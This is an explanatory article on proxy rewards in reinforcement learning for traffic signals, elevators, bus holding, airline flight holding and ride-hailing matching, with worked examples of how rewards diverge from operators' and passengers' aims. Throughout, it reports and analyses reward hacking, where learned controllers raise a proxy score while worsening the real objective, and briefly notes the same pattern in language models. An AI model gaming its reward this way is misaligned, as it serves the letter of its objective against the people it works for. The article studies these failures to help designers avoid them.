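# Proxy rewards and operators' objectives in reinforcement learning for operational control

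## What is a proxy reward, and why do operators need one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each decision it receives a number, called the reward, and over many trials it shifts towards the decisions that earn the most reward in total. Researchers and companies have applied the method to elevators, buses, traffic signals, ride-hailing fleets, airline networks, power grids and the cooling of data centres. In most of these systems, the reward differs from what the operator (the organisation running the system) wants, which may include comfort, fairness and good standing with a regulator as well as speed or low cost. A reward used in place of the operator's objective is called a proxy reward. Operators usually need one because the objective itself works poorly as a training signal or can't be used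 as one at all.

### How a traffic signal learns

Traffic signal control is one example, and *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual formulation. At each time step, the controller receives the state of the junction: which lights are green, how many cars are standing in each lane, and how long they have stood there. It then takes an action. In some designs it either keeps the current phase (a set of movements that have green together) or moves to the next one; in others it can pick any phase from a list. The policy is the rule that links each state to an action. Traffic then moves, the state changes, and the controller receives a reward *r*, such as minus the number of waiting cars.

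The controller does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the return, a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the signal makes a decision every ten seconds and γ is 0.95. A queue of ten cars one minute from now then counts as much as about seven cars now, and the same queue ten minutes from now counts as less than half a car. With this setting, the signal gains almost no reward by preventing a jam that would form ten minutes later, so choosing γ also means deciding how much later jams matter.

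Many controllers learn by estimating a value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each trial, the estimate moves towards the reward just received plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest value.

Learning of this kind involves many bad decisions, which is a good reason to do it in a simulator rather than on real streets. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 papers on the joint control of several signals and found that 25 used SUMO, a free traffic simulator, and 10 used CityFlow, another simulator; only one paper named no simulator. The simulator limits what a reward can contain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) defines its reward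 as minus the sum of all vehicles' delays, each divided by the largest delay expected at the junction. SUMO does not report delay, so the study uses "time loss", a related figure that SUMO does report.

An operator can impose some objectives, such as safety, as limits on the controller's actions instead of including them in the reward. The controller can choose only among phases whose movements do not conflict. Wei and colleagues list further requirements that apply whatever the reward: three to six seconds of yellow and all-red between phases, and a minimum green long enough for pedestrians to cross.

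### The objective, the metric, the reward and the public

Four things are easy to confuse. The operator's objective is what the organisation wants from the system, including its unwritten aims. The proxy reward is the number that the learning algorithm maximises. An evaluation metric is a measure for judging the finished policy, and it may differ from both the objective and the reward. The fourth is the interests of passengers, pedestrians and residents, which the operator's objective may cover only in part.

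London's bus system keeps all four separate. A public body plans the routes and pays private companies to run them. Transport for London's *London's Bus Contracting and Tendering Process*, a guide from about 2015, describes the terms. On routes with five or more buses an hour, the measure is excess wait time, which is how much longer passengers wait than the advertised frequency would lead them to expect. A company earns a bonus of 1.5% of the contract price for every full 0.1 minute it beats its route's standard, up to 15%. It loses 1% for every 0.1 minute it falls short, up to 10%. Both caps take effect at one minute from the standard, so further changes in reliability beyond that don't affect this payment.

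A company under such a contract has profit among its objectives, and excess wait time is the metric that others apply to it. If it trained a controller to hold buses at stops, the proxy reward might be different from both, such as the evenness of headways (the times between one bus and the next). Passengers also want to arrive unhurt. Transport for London deliberately keeps safety out of the payments, so as not to suggest that a company may trade it against cost, and relies instead on inspections, accident data and the threat of losing the contract. It surveys passengers separately, and an independent watchdog, London TravelWatch, takes up their complaints. *Bus reregulation learning the lessons from London*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Route One, complains from the operators' side that worsening roads have turned the incentive payments into penalties, which are small beside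 turnover but large beside profit. A metric imposed from outside can therefore weigh heavily in an operator's own objective, even when it changes because of roadworks.

At traffic signals, the widest gap is often between the proxy reward and the public's interests. Of the 44 papers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only two used a reward that accounted for pedestrians or other non-vehicle transport, and about a quarter rewarded only short vehicle queues. Such a reward counts a full bus the same as a car carrying only its driver. Zhang and colleagues' own controller is instead penalized for each delayed person, whether on foot or in a vehicle. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that specifying a reward often amounts to a public policy decision. The choice between counting vehicles and counting people is an example, because it determines who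 gets the green light.

### Why the objective itself will not do

Traffic engineers mostly agree that signals should keep journeys short, but Wei and colleagues call travel time hard to use as a reward. Travel time depends on things the signal does not control, such as how fast the driver goes on an open road. The controller usually has no information about where each car is heading. Travel time can also be measured only when the trip ends, after several junctions have each taken many actions. If a car arrives two minutes late, the delay does not show which of forty phase changes caused it. Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos (2025), in *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that network travel time cannot be observed at the moment of decision or credited to a single action.

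Researchers therefore reward quantities that they can measure immediately after an action, such as queue length, waiting time, speed or the number of cars that got through. Some of these are closely related to travel time. For example, counting the waiting cars once a second and adding up the counts gives their total waiting time. A car that waits three seconds and another that waits five add eight to the sum. Reducing this sum also reduces total travel time, provided that the cars' time in motion stays the same, the count covers the whole network and discounting does not distort the sum. Practical rewards seldom meet all three conditions, and most mix several quantities. Wei and colleagues warn that maximising such a mixture is not guaranteed to minimise travel time.

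Limited sensing is another obstacle. The wire loops under many roads detect a car only as it passes over them, and many junctions have no loops or badly maintained ones. For some other aims, no sensor exists. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) distinguishes a task's fundamental objectives from the outcome variables that can represent them and from the few variables used as reward terms. In its driving example, peak acceleration or jerk represents the objective of avoiding collisions. Part of an objective may be lost at each step, because it may have no measurable counterpart, the counterpart may be unobservable during training, or the controller may be able to improve the measurement without serving the objective.

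Even with perfect sensors, operators would still have conflicting aims, which *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) identifies as the root of the problem. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compares several rewards at one isolated, simulated junction. The other rewards that cut nominal travel time let fewer cars through, raised emissions or behaved unstably. The paper's own reward, which is based on vehicle motion, did best on throughput, queue length and emissions but was only competitive on travel time. The comparison used one junction and one learning algorithm, so the ranking may not hold for a street network. Operators there would surely still have to choose between aims, because this kind of learning algorithm needs a single number as its reward.

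Sometimes nobody has stated the aims. Shi and Knox suggest listing every stated aim and asking why it matters, which can show, for example, that "avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" are both ways to keep the cost down. They say few designers do this, and even experts commonly arrive at a reward by trial and error. Gilbert and colleagues point out that good driving has no perfect definition, so designers use a part of it that everyone accepts, such as avoiding collisions.

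### Written rewards and learned rewards

A designer can write the proxy reward by hand or fit it to data about what people do or prefer. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) contains a typical hand-written one:

r = −0.7 × min(waiting/200, 1) + 0.2 × min(speed/20, 1) − 0.1 × min(fuel/100, 1)

Waiting is in seconds, speed in metres per second and fuel in millilitres. Anyone can read such a formula and look for faults. The first term has one, because the penalty stops growing once the measured waiting time reaches 200 seconds. This cap keeps the numbers in a convenient range, but it means that longer waits add no further penalty when drivers would most want one.

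A learned reward is a statistical model. Designers may fit it to people's choices between alternatives, or to logged behaviour, so that the controller scores higher when it acts as experienced staff have acted. It can capture aims that staff recognise but cannot put into a formula, though its faults are harder to see. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) observes that human feedback may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. Logs preserve old habits along with good judgement. The model also becomes unreliable in situations unlike those in its data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern in language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then drives the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score stops tracking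 quality. A reward learned from train dispatchers' records would run the same risk in heavy snow if the records included little of it.

Shi and Knox's procedure combines the two methods. People list candidate variables, an algorithm selects a low-cost subset of them as the terms of the reward, and the weights are then fitted to answers about which of two hypothetical outcomes is preferable.

### Misweighting, ontology and scope

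Pan and colleagues sorted the faulty rewards in their experiments into three types, and the names are useful well beyond those experiments.

Misweighting means that the proxy contains the right aims but gives them the wrong relative importance. The hand-written formula above shows how easily this happens. Its weights for waiting and fuel are 0.7 and 0.1, but their relative importance depends just as much on the divisors. Below the caps, one second of waiting is penalised as much as 3.5 millilitres of fuel. The fuel divisor is 100 in the formula but 50 in the paper's text, which would change the rate to 1.75 millilitres. That one constant could give a city that cared about emissions half the fuel penalty it intended. Wei and colleagues report that small differences in weights can lead to dramatically different results, and that no principled method exists for choosing them.

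In ontological misspecification, the proxy measures a different quantity from the one the operator wants, such as average speed instead of journey time. If 18 cars move at 15 metres per second along a main road while two wait at a red light on a side street, the average speed is 13.5 metres per second, which is a good score. Keeping the side street's light red can maintain that score, but the two waiting drivers' journey times then grow without limit.

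Scope misspecification means measuring the right quantity over too small a part of the system, the population or the day. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Traffic signals that each learn only from their own junction run a similar risk. Rezaali and colleagues warn that one signal may starve neighbouring junctions of traffic or send queues back into them, so they add a regional term to each junction's reward. A narrow scope can also be deliberate. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates seven junctions in Atlanta and excludes from each junction's reward the delay that cars met at earlier junctions. Including that delay would have given cars on the main road priority over those on the side streets, because main-road cars would have arrived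 with delay already accumulated.

### Reward hacking and poor training

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. The true reward is the formula that researchers write down in an experiment to represent the objective. The traffic signal that holds the side street at red forever is an example. Its policy is a good solution to the wrong problem, so nothing has malfunctioned. Gilbert and colleagues describe such behaviour as following the letter of the task but not its spirit. Usage varies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* applies the term wherever the proxy greatly overrates some action in some state, which would include faults that no policy ever exploits. Theorists also have a formal definition, which compares how the two rewards rank pairs of policies.

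A poorly trained policy can deliver service as bad as a hacked policy's, but it also scores badly on the proxy. For example, a traffic signal that flickers between phases after too little training wastes green time, which worsens queues, speeds and journey times. More training should help such a policy, but it may make a hacked one worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) identifies the tell-tale sign of hacking as a proxy score that rises from one stage of training to the next while an independent assessment of the task falls. This sign can be absent, because a policy may exploit the proxy's fault from the start, in which case there is no fall to observe.

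The reward can also be at fault when a policy scores low on both measures. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows mathematically that learning can stall near a bad option if its proxy reward is above the policy's current average but too low for it to be the final choice. The remedy is then a better reward, even though no reward hacking has occurred. Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure that can occur even when the reward is correct. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as pursuing goals after deployment that conflict with those the training objective encoded.

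All these diagnoses need a measurement other than the proxy. In an experiment, researchers can use the true reward. A bus company or a city has no formula for the true reward, so it has to rely on metrics not used in training, such as completed journey times, complaints or passenger surveys.

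## How can a waiting-time reward mislead a controller?

Waiting time is an attractive reward because passengers dislike waiting and an operator can measure at least some of it soon after each action. But the term covers several quantities, and the choice among them can change which policy scores better. The designer has to decide when a wait ends (for a ride-hailing passenger, at the match with a driver or at the pick-up), whether one long wait is worse than several short ones, whether time on board counts, and whose waits to include in the average.

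### Four measures of an elevator's service

In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning* (1995), Crites and Barto simulated a ten-storey building with four elevator cars during the afternoon rush, when most people are going down to the lobby. A separate learner controlled each car and decided whether to stop at the next floor or pass it, and all four learners received the same reward.

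Crites and Barto list four possible objectives: the average wait, the average time in the system (waiting plus riding), the percentage of passengers who wait longer than some limit (usually 60 seconds), and the sum of squared waits. They chose the sum of squared waits, which tends to keep waits short and encourage fair service. For example, two passengers who wait 30 seconds each have the same average wait as two who wait 10 and 50 seconds, but the squares add up to 1,800 in the even case and 2,600 in the uneven one, so minimizing the sum favors the even case.

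The table gives some of the results for downward traffic only. The first five controllers are hand-designed, and the sector-based one resembles those in many real buildings.

| Controller | Average wait (s) | Average squared wait | Average time in system (s) | Waiting over 60 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector-based | 21.4 | 674 | 47.7 | 1.12 |
| Dynamic load balancing | 19.4 | 658 | 53.2 | 2.74 |
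| Longest queue first | 19.1 | 534 | 46.6 | 0.89 |
| Finite intervisit minimisation | 16.0 | 359 | 47.9 | 0.11 |
| Empty the system | 15.1 | 338 | 47.1 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 313 | 41.7 | 0.07 |

The measures rank the hand-designed controllers differently. Load balancing has a shorter average wait than the sector-based controller, but its passengers spend 5.5 seconds longer in the system and more than twice as many of them wait over a minute. "Empty the system" is better than finite intervisit minimisation on three measures but clearly worse on the fourth.

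The learned controller came first on all four, although its reward covered only waiting. Its passengers spent 5.4 seconds less in the system than those of "empty the system", with only 0.4 seconds of that from shorter waits and the other 5 from shorter rides. In this building, rewarding short waits also indirectly rewarded short rides, probably because a car that is slow to reach the lobby also returns late to the upper floors, where passengers then wait longer.

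The agreement was less complete in traffic that was not part of the controllers' training. When Crites and Barto added two upward passengers a minute at the lobby, the learned controllers still had the shortest average wait, at 16.9 seconds, but 1.4% to 1.5% of their passengers waited over a minute, compared with 0.5% under an older controller, finite intervisit minimisation. A building manager who mainly wanted to avoid waits of over a minute should have chosen the older controller. With four upward passengers a minute, the learned controllers again had a smaller share of passengers waiting over a minute.

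"Squared waits" can mean the squares of people's completed waits or the squares of their waits so far, added up over time. Crites and Barto's controller accumulates a penalty continuously, and they give the sum of the squared waits so far of everyone still waiting as an example. Over a wait of W seconds, this adds up to W³/3 (before discounting), so a 60-second wait adds eight times as much penalty as a 30-second one. Squaring the completed wait would make it four times as much. To get a total proportional to W², the designer would have to use the unsquared wait so far as the penalty at each moment, which adds up to W²/2. Designers of rewards for traffic signals face the same choice between penalizing the number of vehicles waiting and penalizing how long they have waited.

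A real elevator also lacks most of the waiting-time data, because it registers when the first person presses the button but not when others join the queue. Crites and Barto therefore tried a version of the reward that estimates later arrivals from the time between recent button presses. It did slightly better than the version that used the simulator's exact waiting times. They suggest this was probably because the algorithm was learning averages anyway.

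### Averaging over buses or over passengers

On a frequent bus route, many passengers turn up without checking a timetable. Their average wait depends on how evenly the buses are spaced as well as how many there are.

Suppose that passengers arrive at a stop at a steady rate of λ a minute and can all board the next bus. During a headway of H minutes, λH passengers arrive. Their waits range from H minutes down to zero and average H/2, so together they wait λH²/2 passenger-minutes. Adding this up over many headways and dividing by the total number of passengers gives

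mean wait = E[H²] / (2E[H])

where E stands for the average over headways. The arrival rate cancels out. If two headways are both 10 minutes, the mean wait is (100 + 100)/(2 × 20) = 5 minutes. If they are 5 and 15 minutes, it is (25 + 225)/40 = 6.25 minutes, although the same number of buses has run. The long gap matters more because three times as many people arrive during it as during the short one. In the terms of London's bus contracts, the additional 1.25 minutes is excess wait time.

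A designer could easily miss this by taking half of each headway as the wait for that bus and then averaging over buses. That gives (5 + 5)/2 = 5 minutes for the even service and (2.5 + 7.5)/2 = 5 minutes for the uneven one. It would also give 5 minutes if the two buses arrived together every 20 minutes, although the true mean wait would then be 10 minutes. Preventing bunching, in which buses on the same line catch up with each other, would therefore not increase the controller's reward.

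Bunching persists because it reinforces itself. A late bus has more people waiting for it at each stop, so it takes longer to load and falls further behind. The bus following it has fewer people to load and catches up. The usual remedy is holding, which means keeping a bus at a stop after its passengers have boarded.

### Waiting against riding

Holding a bus helps people waiting further along the route but delays those on board, so the decision to hold depends heavily on how much weight each group's time gets. In a small example, a bus is 5 minutes behind the bus in front and 15 minutes ahead of the next one. It has 15 riders aboard, and two passengers a minute arrive at the stops downstream. The controller can hold the bus for 5 minutes, which would make both gaps 10 minutes.

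The passengers who arrive during the two gaps wait 25 + 225 = 250 passenger-minutes without the hold and 100 + 100 = 200 with it. The hold saves 50 passenger-minutes of waiting but adds 15 × 5 = 75 passenger-minutes of riding.

Suppose holding a bus saves passengers a total of 50 minutes of waiting but adds 75 minutes of riding. If the reward counts only waiting, the controller holds the bus. If it counts waiting and riding equally, the hold is a net loss of 25 minutes, so the controller lets the bus go. If a minute of waiting counts twice as much as a minute of riding, the saving counts as 100 minutes against 75, and the controller holds the bus again. The decision changes when a minute of waiting counts 1.5 times as much as a minute of riding. All three controllers could reasonably be described as reducing passengers' waiting.

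If the controller can choose any length of hold, the best length varies gradually with the weight on riding time. Holding for x minutes changes waiting by 2x² − 20x passenger-minutes and adds 15x passenger-minutes of riding, so each further minute saves less waiting than the one before but adds the same amount of riding. The best hold is 1.25 minutes with equal weights, about 3.1 minutes if waiting counts twice as much as riding, and the full 5 minutes if riding has no weight. The example leaves out people who can't board a full bus and any later holds, both of which would change the figures.

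### Three rewards for holding a bus

Recent papers on bus holding make this exchange in different ways. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Single agent robust deep reinforcement learning for bus fleet control*, reward only even headways. After each stop, the controller loses points for how far the headways in front of and behind the bus are from a target τ, with more weight on whichever is further off. It also loses half the difference between the two headways, and a fixed 20 points if either is too far from the target. With headways in seconds and a target of 10 minutes, the bus in the example scores about −600 before the 5-minute hold and 0 after it, however many riders are aboard.

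Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, add a price for holding:

r = −(standard deviation of the spacings between buses) − w × a

Here *a* is the length of the hold as a fraction of the longest one allowed, and *w* is a weight that the operator chooses. The penalty discourages needless holds, but it is the same for an empty bus as for a full one. Shen and colleagues ignore passenger load because they want to train controllers from ordinary GPS logs, without experimenting on passengers, and such logs contain no passenger counts. Spacing is also a distance, so a given spacing does not correspond to a fixed headway where traffic speeds vary. Two buses a kilometre apart are two minutes apart at 30 kilometres an hour and six minutes apart at 10.

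*Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) replaces the team's earlier reward for even headways with one based on passengers' time. At every moment, the new reward subtracts two points for each person waiting anywhere in the system and one for each person on a bus.

The rewards favor different actions when the bus in the example is full. With 60 riders aboard, the 5-minute hold still saves 50 passenger-minutes of waiting but adds 300 passenger-minutes of riding. The table shows what a controller would do if it could choose only between that hold and no hold.

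| Reward | 15 riders aboard | 60 riders aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting only | Hold | Hold |
| Even headways (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | Hold | Hold |
| Even spacing with a price for holding (Shen and colleagues) | Depends on *w* | Same as with 15 |
| Waiting and riding, equal weights | Do not hold | Do not hold |
| Waiting and riding, 2:1 (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) | Hold | Do not hold |

For a given number of buses, even headways minimise the mean wait of passengers who arrive at random. They are therefore a good proxy for short waits, but not for passengers' total time when buses are crowded. The 2025 paper's main result is a higher total reward than three other methods, about −430,000 compared with −530,000. The higher reward shows that service was more regular, but it does not measure how much time passengers gained or lost.

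### Journeys that never finish

Full passenger time also has a weakness, which Zhang, Zheng and Zhang found while developing their 2026 controller. Each simulated run covers 12 directional bus services and lasts 24,000 seconds (6 hours 40 minutes). People who have not reached their destination by then stay in the count, and the evaluation metric divides the total by everyone who set out, so the controller can't improve its score by dropping stranded passengers from the count. But their time is counted only until the run ends. Someone who begins waiting five minutes before the end adds at most five minutes, even if no bus would have come for an hour.

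A lower total could therefore coincide with more unfinished journeys. The original learned policy averaged 2,623 seconds of weighted time per passenger and left 610 journeys unfinished. Hand-written adjustments, which mostly shortened the policy's holds, cut the average to 2,485 seconds but raised the number of unfinished journeys to 655.

The last bus on a line contributed to the problem. If it runs ahead with few people aboard, its riders save time, but passengers who reach a stop after it has left have no later bus to catch. The team added a rule that holds a bus for 60 seconds when it is at most a quarter full, has a bus ahead but none behind, and still has passengers arriving to use it. The rule operates from 15% to 75% of the way through the run. In 1,350 new simulated runs covering this policy and eight others, it cut weighted time to 2,393 seconds per passenger and unfinished journeys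 to 578. Both measures improved in all ten independent sets of traffic and demand conditions.

The rule also improved performance as measured by the reward, so the reward cannot have been the only problem. The learned policy had also failed to find the best holds for that reward. Only 3.7% of the recorded actions in those last-bus situations were holds of 30 seconds or more, so the training data offered little help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future controller would need better data on these situations and an explicit limit on unfinished journeys or a penalty for them. All these results come from simulators, unlike those of the Chicago bus pilots.

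### Passengers who drop out of the average

Average waiting time is a much more misleading reward if it covers only the passengers who were served. Suppose that nine people wait 4 minutes each and a tenth person, at a distant stop, waits 24 minutes, so the average is 6 minutes. If the bus skips the distant stop, the average over those served falls to 4 minutes, and the controller improves its score by a third by not picking up the tenth passenger.

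*AlphaTransit* (Poudel, Swaminathan and Li, 2026) guards against this problem when designing bus routes, a different task from holding buses. Its reward penalises the average waiting and riding times of served passengers only, which alone would create an incentive to serve fewer people. Two other terms oppose that incentive. The service term is the number of passengers carried divided by all travel demand in the city, which the routes cannot change, so every passenger left behind lowers the score. The coverage term rewards the share of demand that the routes can reach.

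With a fixed denominator, such terms penalize abandoning passengers, but they work only if their weights are large enough. In this reward, each minute of average waiting subtracts 20/30 of a point, each percentage point of the city's demand served adds 0.45 points, and each percentage point within reach adds 0.6. Suppose the buses carry 15% of the city's demand with an average wait of 15 minutes, and a group making up one of those 15 percentage points waits 30 minutes. Dropping that group lowers the average wait to 13.9 minutes, which adds about 0.71 points, but the service term falls by 0.45. With the service term alone, dropping the group therefore raises the reward. If the routes also no longer reach the group, the coverage term falls by 0.6, and dropping the group lowers the reward overall.

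Evaluation metrics need the same care. Poudel and colleagues calculate the service rate as a share of the demand that the network can reach, so omitting a neighbourhood from the routes does not in itself lower the score. By that metric, their method served 54.6% of reachable demand when 30% of trips were assigned to buses, compared with 42.8% for the real routes of Bloomington, Indiana. The city's planners also had aims that the simulation did not score, such as equity and staying within a budget.

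Passengers can also drop out of the count by choosing to leave. *Gym4ReaL*, a set of test problems by Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), includes a simplified, one-car version of the 1995 elevator problem. Each floor has room for a queue of three, and anyone who arrives to find it full takes the stairs. The controller is penalized for people in the queues and in the car but not for those on the stairs. Once a neglected floor has three people waiting, its penalty is the same whether thirty others walk down or none do.

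The reward also contains a bonus for each passenger delivered to the ground floor. Salaorni and colleagues include it to speed up learning, but it also helps because the controller gets no bonus for a passenger who walks. It is a weaker safeguard than a share of total demand, because a delivery from the first floor brings the same bonus as one from the fourth and takes less time. A large bonus could therefore favour short trips from the lower floors.

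### Thresholds, caps and held flights

Airlines face a larger version of the bus-holding problem. If an incoming flight is late, the airline can hold a departing one so that connecting passengers catch it, but this delays everyone already aboard and can delay the aircraft's later flights. Malladi, Murugappan and colleagues (2021), in *To hold or not to hold?*, describe a common rule of holding a flight for up to 15 minutes if it is still expected to arrive within 15 minutes of schedule. They trained controllers to make the decision instead, in a simulator based on the operations of two airlines with about 460 and 1,600 flights a day.

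The measure of a passenger's dissatisfaction is zero if the passenger reaches the final destination no more than 15 minutes late. Beyond that, it is the delay divided by a constant Δ, capped at 1. The passengers' utility is one minus this measure, averaged over passengers. A second utility, for the airline, falls as the flight gets later.

Two weights combine them. The first, α, sets the importance of passengers relative to the airline:

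R = α × (passengers' utility) + (1 − α) × (airline's utility)

The controller calculates R once for the individual flight and once for the rest of the network. For the network, it traces later delays back to the holds that contributed to them. The second weight, β, sets the importance of the flight relative to the network. Malladi and colleagues set both weights to 0.75. Raising α saved more connections, with diminishing returns, and steadily lowered punctuality. Changing β made little difference except near its extremes.

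Compared with the 15-minute rule, the best controller cut missed connections by about 50% at both airlines, but on-time arrivals fell by about 5% at the smaller airline and 8% at the larger. Part of the reduction in missed connections came from allowing the controller to hold flights for up to 30 minutes. Compared with a rule that had the same 30-minute limit, the controller cut missed connections by about a quarter, and on-time arrivals fell by 3% and 6%.

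Much of the benefit came from slack in the timetable. Without any holding, the smaller airline's flights left almost 3 minutes late on average but arrived more than 5 minutes early. The 15-minute threshold lets a controller use this slack without penalty. A passenger who would have arrived 5 minutes early and instead arrives 14 minutes late has lost 19 minutes, but the measure of dissatisfaction is still zero. This may suit an airline whose punctuality statistics use the same threshold, but it may not reflect how the passenger feels about the delay.

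The threshold also makes dissatisfaction jump. If Δ were three hours, for instance, dissatisfaction would go from 0 at 14 minutes late to 0.089 at 16 minutes, then rise by only 0.078 over the next 14 minutes. The controller would gain more by reducing one passenger's delay from 16 minutes to 14 than by reducing another's from 30 to 16. The elevator measure based on 60 seconds has the same fault, with no gradual rise after the jump, so once a passenger has waited 61 seconds, a controller with that reward gains nothing by collecting them soon.

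A cap hides differences among the passengers who are worst off. With Δ at three hours, someone who misses a connection and arrives four hours late counts the same as someone who has to wait until the next day. Malladi and colleagues point out that a missed connection is worse when later flights are infrequent, but their reward does not reflect this above Δ. The cap is still useful because, like the 200-second cap in the traffic signal formula, it stops one extreme case from dominating. A squared penalty has the opposite effect, because each further minute adds more to the penalty than the last.

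The results depended heavily on the shape of the airline's own utility. In one version of the reward for the larger airline, that utility stayed at its maximum until a flight was 30 minutes late, then dropped to zero. With the resulting controller, 83,323 passengers missed connections and 81.9% of flights arrived on time. The simple 15-minute rule did better on both measures, with 43,149 missed connections and 82.3% of flights on time. When the utility instead fell gradually between 15 and 30 minutes, missed connections dropped to 47,137 and on-time arrivals to 79.9%.

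The final version kept the gradual fall but counted only the passengers at risk of missing a connection. Missed connections dropped to 23,402 and punctuality to 76.2%. Passengers already on board no longer counted in the passengers' utility, so their delay mattered only through the lateness of the flight, and lateness beyond 30 minutes had no further effect. Once a flight is half an hour late, only the effect on the rest of the network discourages another hold. Malladi and colleagues advise airlines to stop holding flights during network-wide delays, when many flights would already be that late.

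## What goes wrong with fixed weights and penalties?

Malladi and colleagues had to choose two weights for their airline reward, and most operational rewards contain at least one number of this kind. The choice is particularly hard when the operator has a limit to keep, such as a maximum share of late passengers or a safe range of temperatures. The usual reward then has the form

reward = −cost − λ × violation

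The violation may be a count, such as the number of late passengers, or an amount, such as degrees above a limit. The fixed penalty, λ (lambda), applies to each unit of violation. If λ is 10, the controller gains by breaking the limit by one unit whenever this saves more than 10 units of cost.

That price is right if every violation costs the operator the same amount. London's bus contracts come close, because they deduct a set amount for every 0.1 minute by which a route misses its standard. Most limits don't meet this condition. Two degrees of overheating may do far more than twice the damage of one, and a missed bus matters more at midnight than at noon. The limit may also be a target for the whole service, such as no more than 5% of requests late. Such a target doesn't determine a price by itself, because the λ that would produce 5% depends on what it costs to avoid each violation, which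 changes with traffic, demand and energy prices.

### A 5% target that no fixed penalty meets

Suppose a ride-hailing company wants at most 5% of its responses to be late. Preventing a late response costs 3 units off-peak and 8 at peak, when drivers are scarce. Peak hours account for 20% of requests.

| Fixed penalty λ | Late requests | Average cost of prevention per request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 100% | 0 |
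| Between 3 and 8 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Above 8 | 0% | 4.0 |

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation. If the controller can distinguish only peak from off-peak, no such policy makes exactly 5% of requests late. At λ = 8, preventing a late response at peak costs as much as the penalty. The controller could meet the target by being late for a quarter of peak requests, at an average cost of 3.6, but it would get the same reward by being late for all of them or none. Small errors in the learned values would therefore determine how many are late.

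Real costs vary more smoothly, which makes the jump less abrupt. If the cost at peak ranged evenly from 4 to 12, a λ of 10 would leave a quarter of peak requests late and meet the target exactly. The company would still have to find that value, and it would need to change when costs did. If bad weather raised every peak cost by 2, half of the peak requests would cost more than 10 to serve on time, and the overall late share would double to 10%.

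### Two kinds of waiting in ride-hailing

In *RAST-MoE-RL*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested fixed weights in a simulated ride-hailing service. The worst choice of weights left passengers waiting 37 minutes to be assigned a driver. When a request comes in, the platform can match it with a driver at once or hold it while more requests and drivers arrive. Holding lengthens the matching wait, from request to assignment, but may shorten the pickup wait, from assignment to the driver's arrival, because the platform has more possible pairs to choose from. At each step, the controller decides for every zone of the city whether to match or hold.

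The data are 2019 Uber and Lyft trip records, published by California's regulator, for San Francisco, which had about 170,000 completed trips a day. Tang and colleagues trained the controllers on several separate periods, both busy and quiet, and tested them on periods not used in training. The main model is a neural network with 16 sub-networks, called experts, four of which are active for each decision. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm.

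The table gives the test results for this model. The weighted total is the sum of each wait multiplied by its weight, so a lower total is better under those weights. The last column applies the same weights to the waits under the policy trained with Tang and colleagues' adaptive reward.

| Weights, matching : pickup | Matching wait (s) | Pickup wait (s) | Sum of waits (s) | Weighted total | Weighted total of the adaptive policy |
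|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:8 | 2,236 | 456 | 2,692 | 5,884 | 4,373 |
| 1:4 | 1,387 | 501 | 1,888 | 3,391 | 2,277 |
| 1:1 | 283 | 508 | 791 | 791 | 705 |
| 2:1 | 291 | 511 | 802 | 1,093 | 886 |
| 3:1 | 278 | 532 | 810 | 1,366 | 1,067 |
| 4:1 | 257 | 536 | 793 | 1,564 | 1,248 |
| 8:1 | 0 | 1,746 | 1,746 | 1,746 | 1,972 |
| Adaptive | 181 | 524 | 705 | – | – |

The model did not collapse at weight ratios from 1:1 to 4:1, where the sum of the two waits stayed between 791 and 810 seconds. Raising the ratio to 8:1 more than tripled the pickup wait, to 29 minutes. A designer who had tried only the middle four settings would have had no warning of this. Models with 8 and 32 experts, and one with a different training method, failed at the same extremes.

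Tang and colleagues describe the extreme results as reward hacking. The weighted totals support this for the 8:1 policy, which had the best total in the table under its own weights. But the 1:8 policy's total under its own weights was 5,884, worse than the 4,347 the 1:1 policy would have had under those weights. Holding requests for 37 minutes was therefore a poor choice even for a company that cared eight times as much about pickup waits. Discounting may be part of the cause, because a controller that puts off a match also puts off the pickup penalty, which then counts for less.

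The 8:1 result is also puzzling. Tang and colleagues say that this policy always matches immediately, yet a simple rule that immediately assigns the nearest available driver had a matching wait of 212 seconds and a pickup wait of 825 seconds. They explain that under the rule new passengers must wait once nearby drivers run out, but not why the learned policy had no such wait or why its pickups took twice as long as the rule's.

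The adaptive reward produced the lowest sum of waits, 11% lower than with the best fixed weights. Tang and colleagues write that it shortened both waits, but its pickup wait was 16 seconds longer than with 1:1 weights. The adaptive policy also outscored most of the fixed-weight policies when scored with those policies' own weights, so its advantage probably came partly from easier learning and only partly from a better balance between the two waits.

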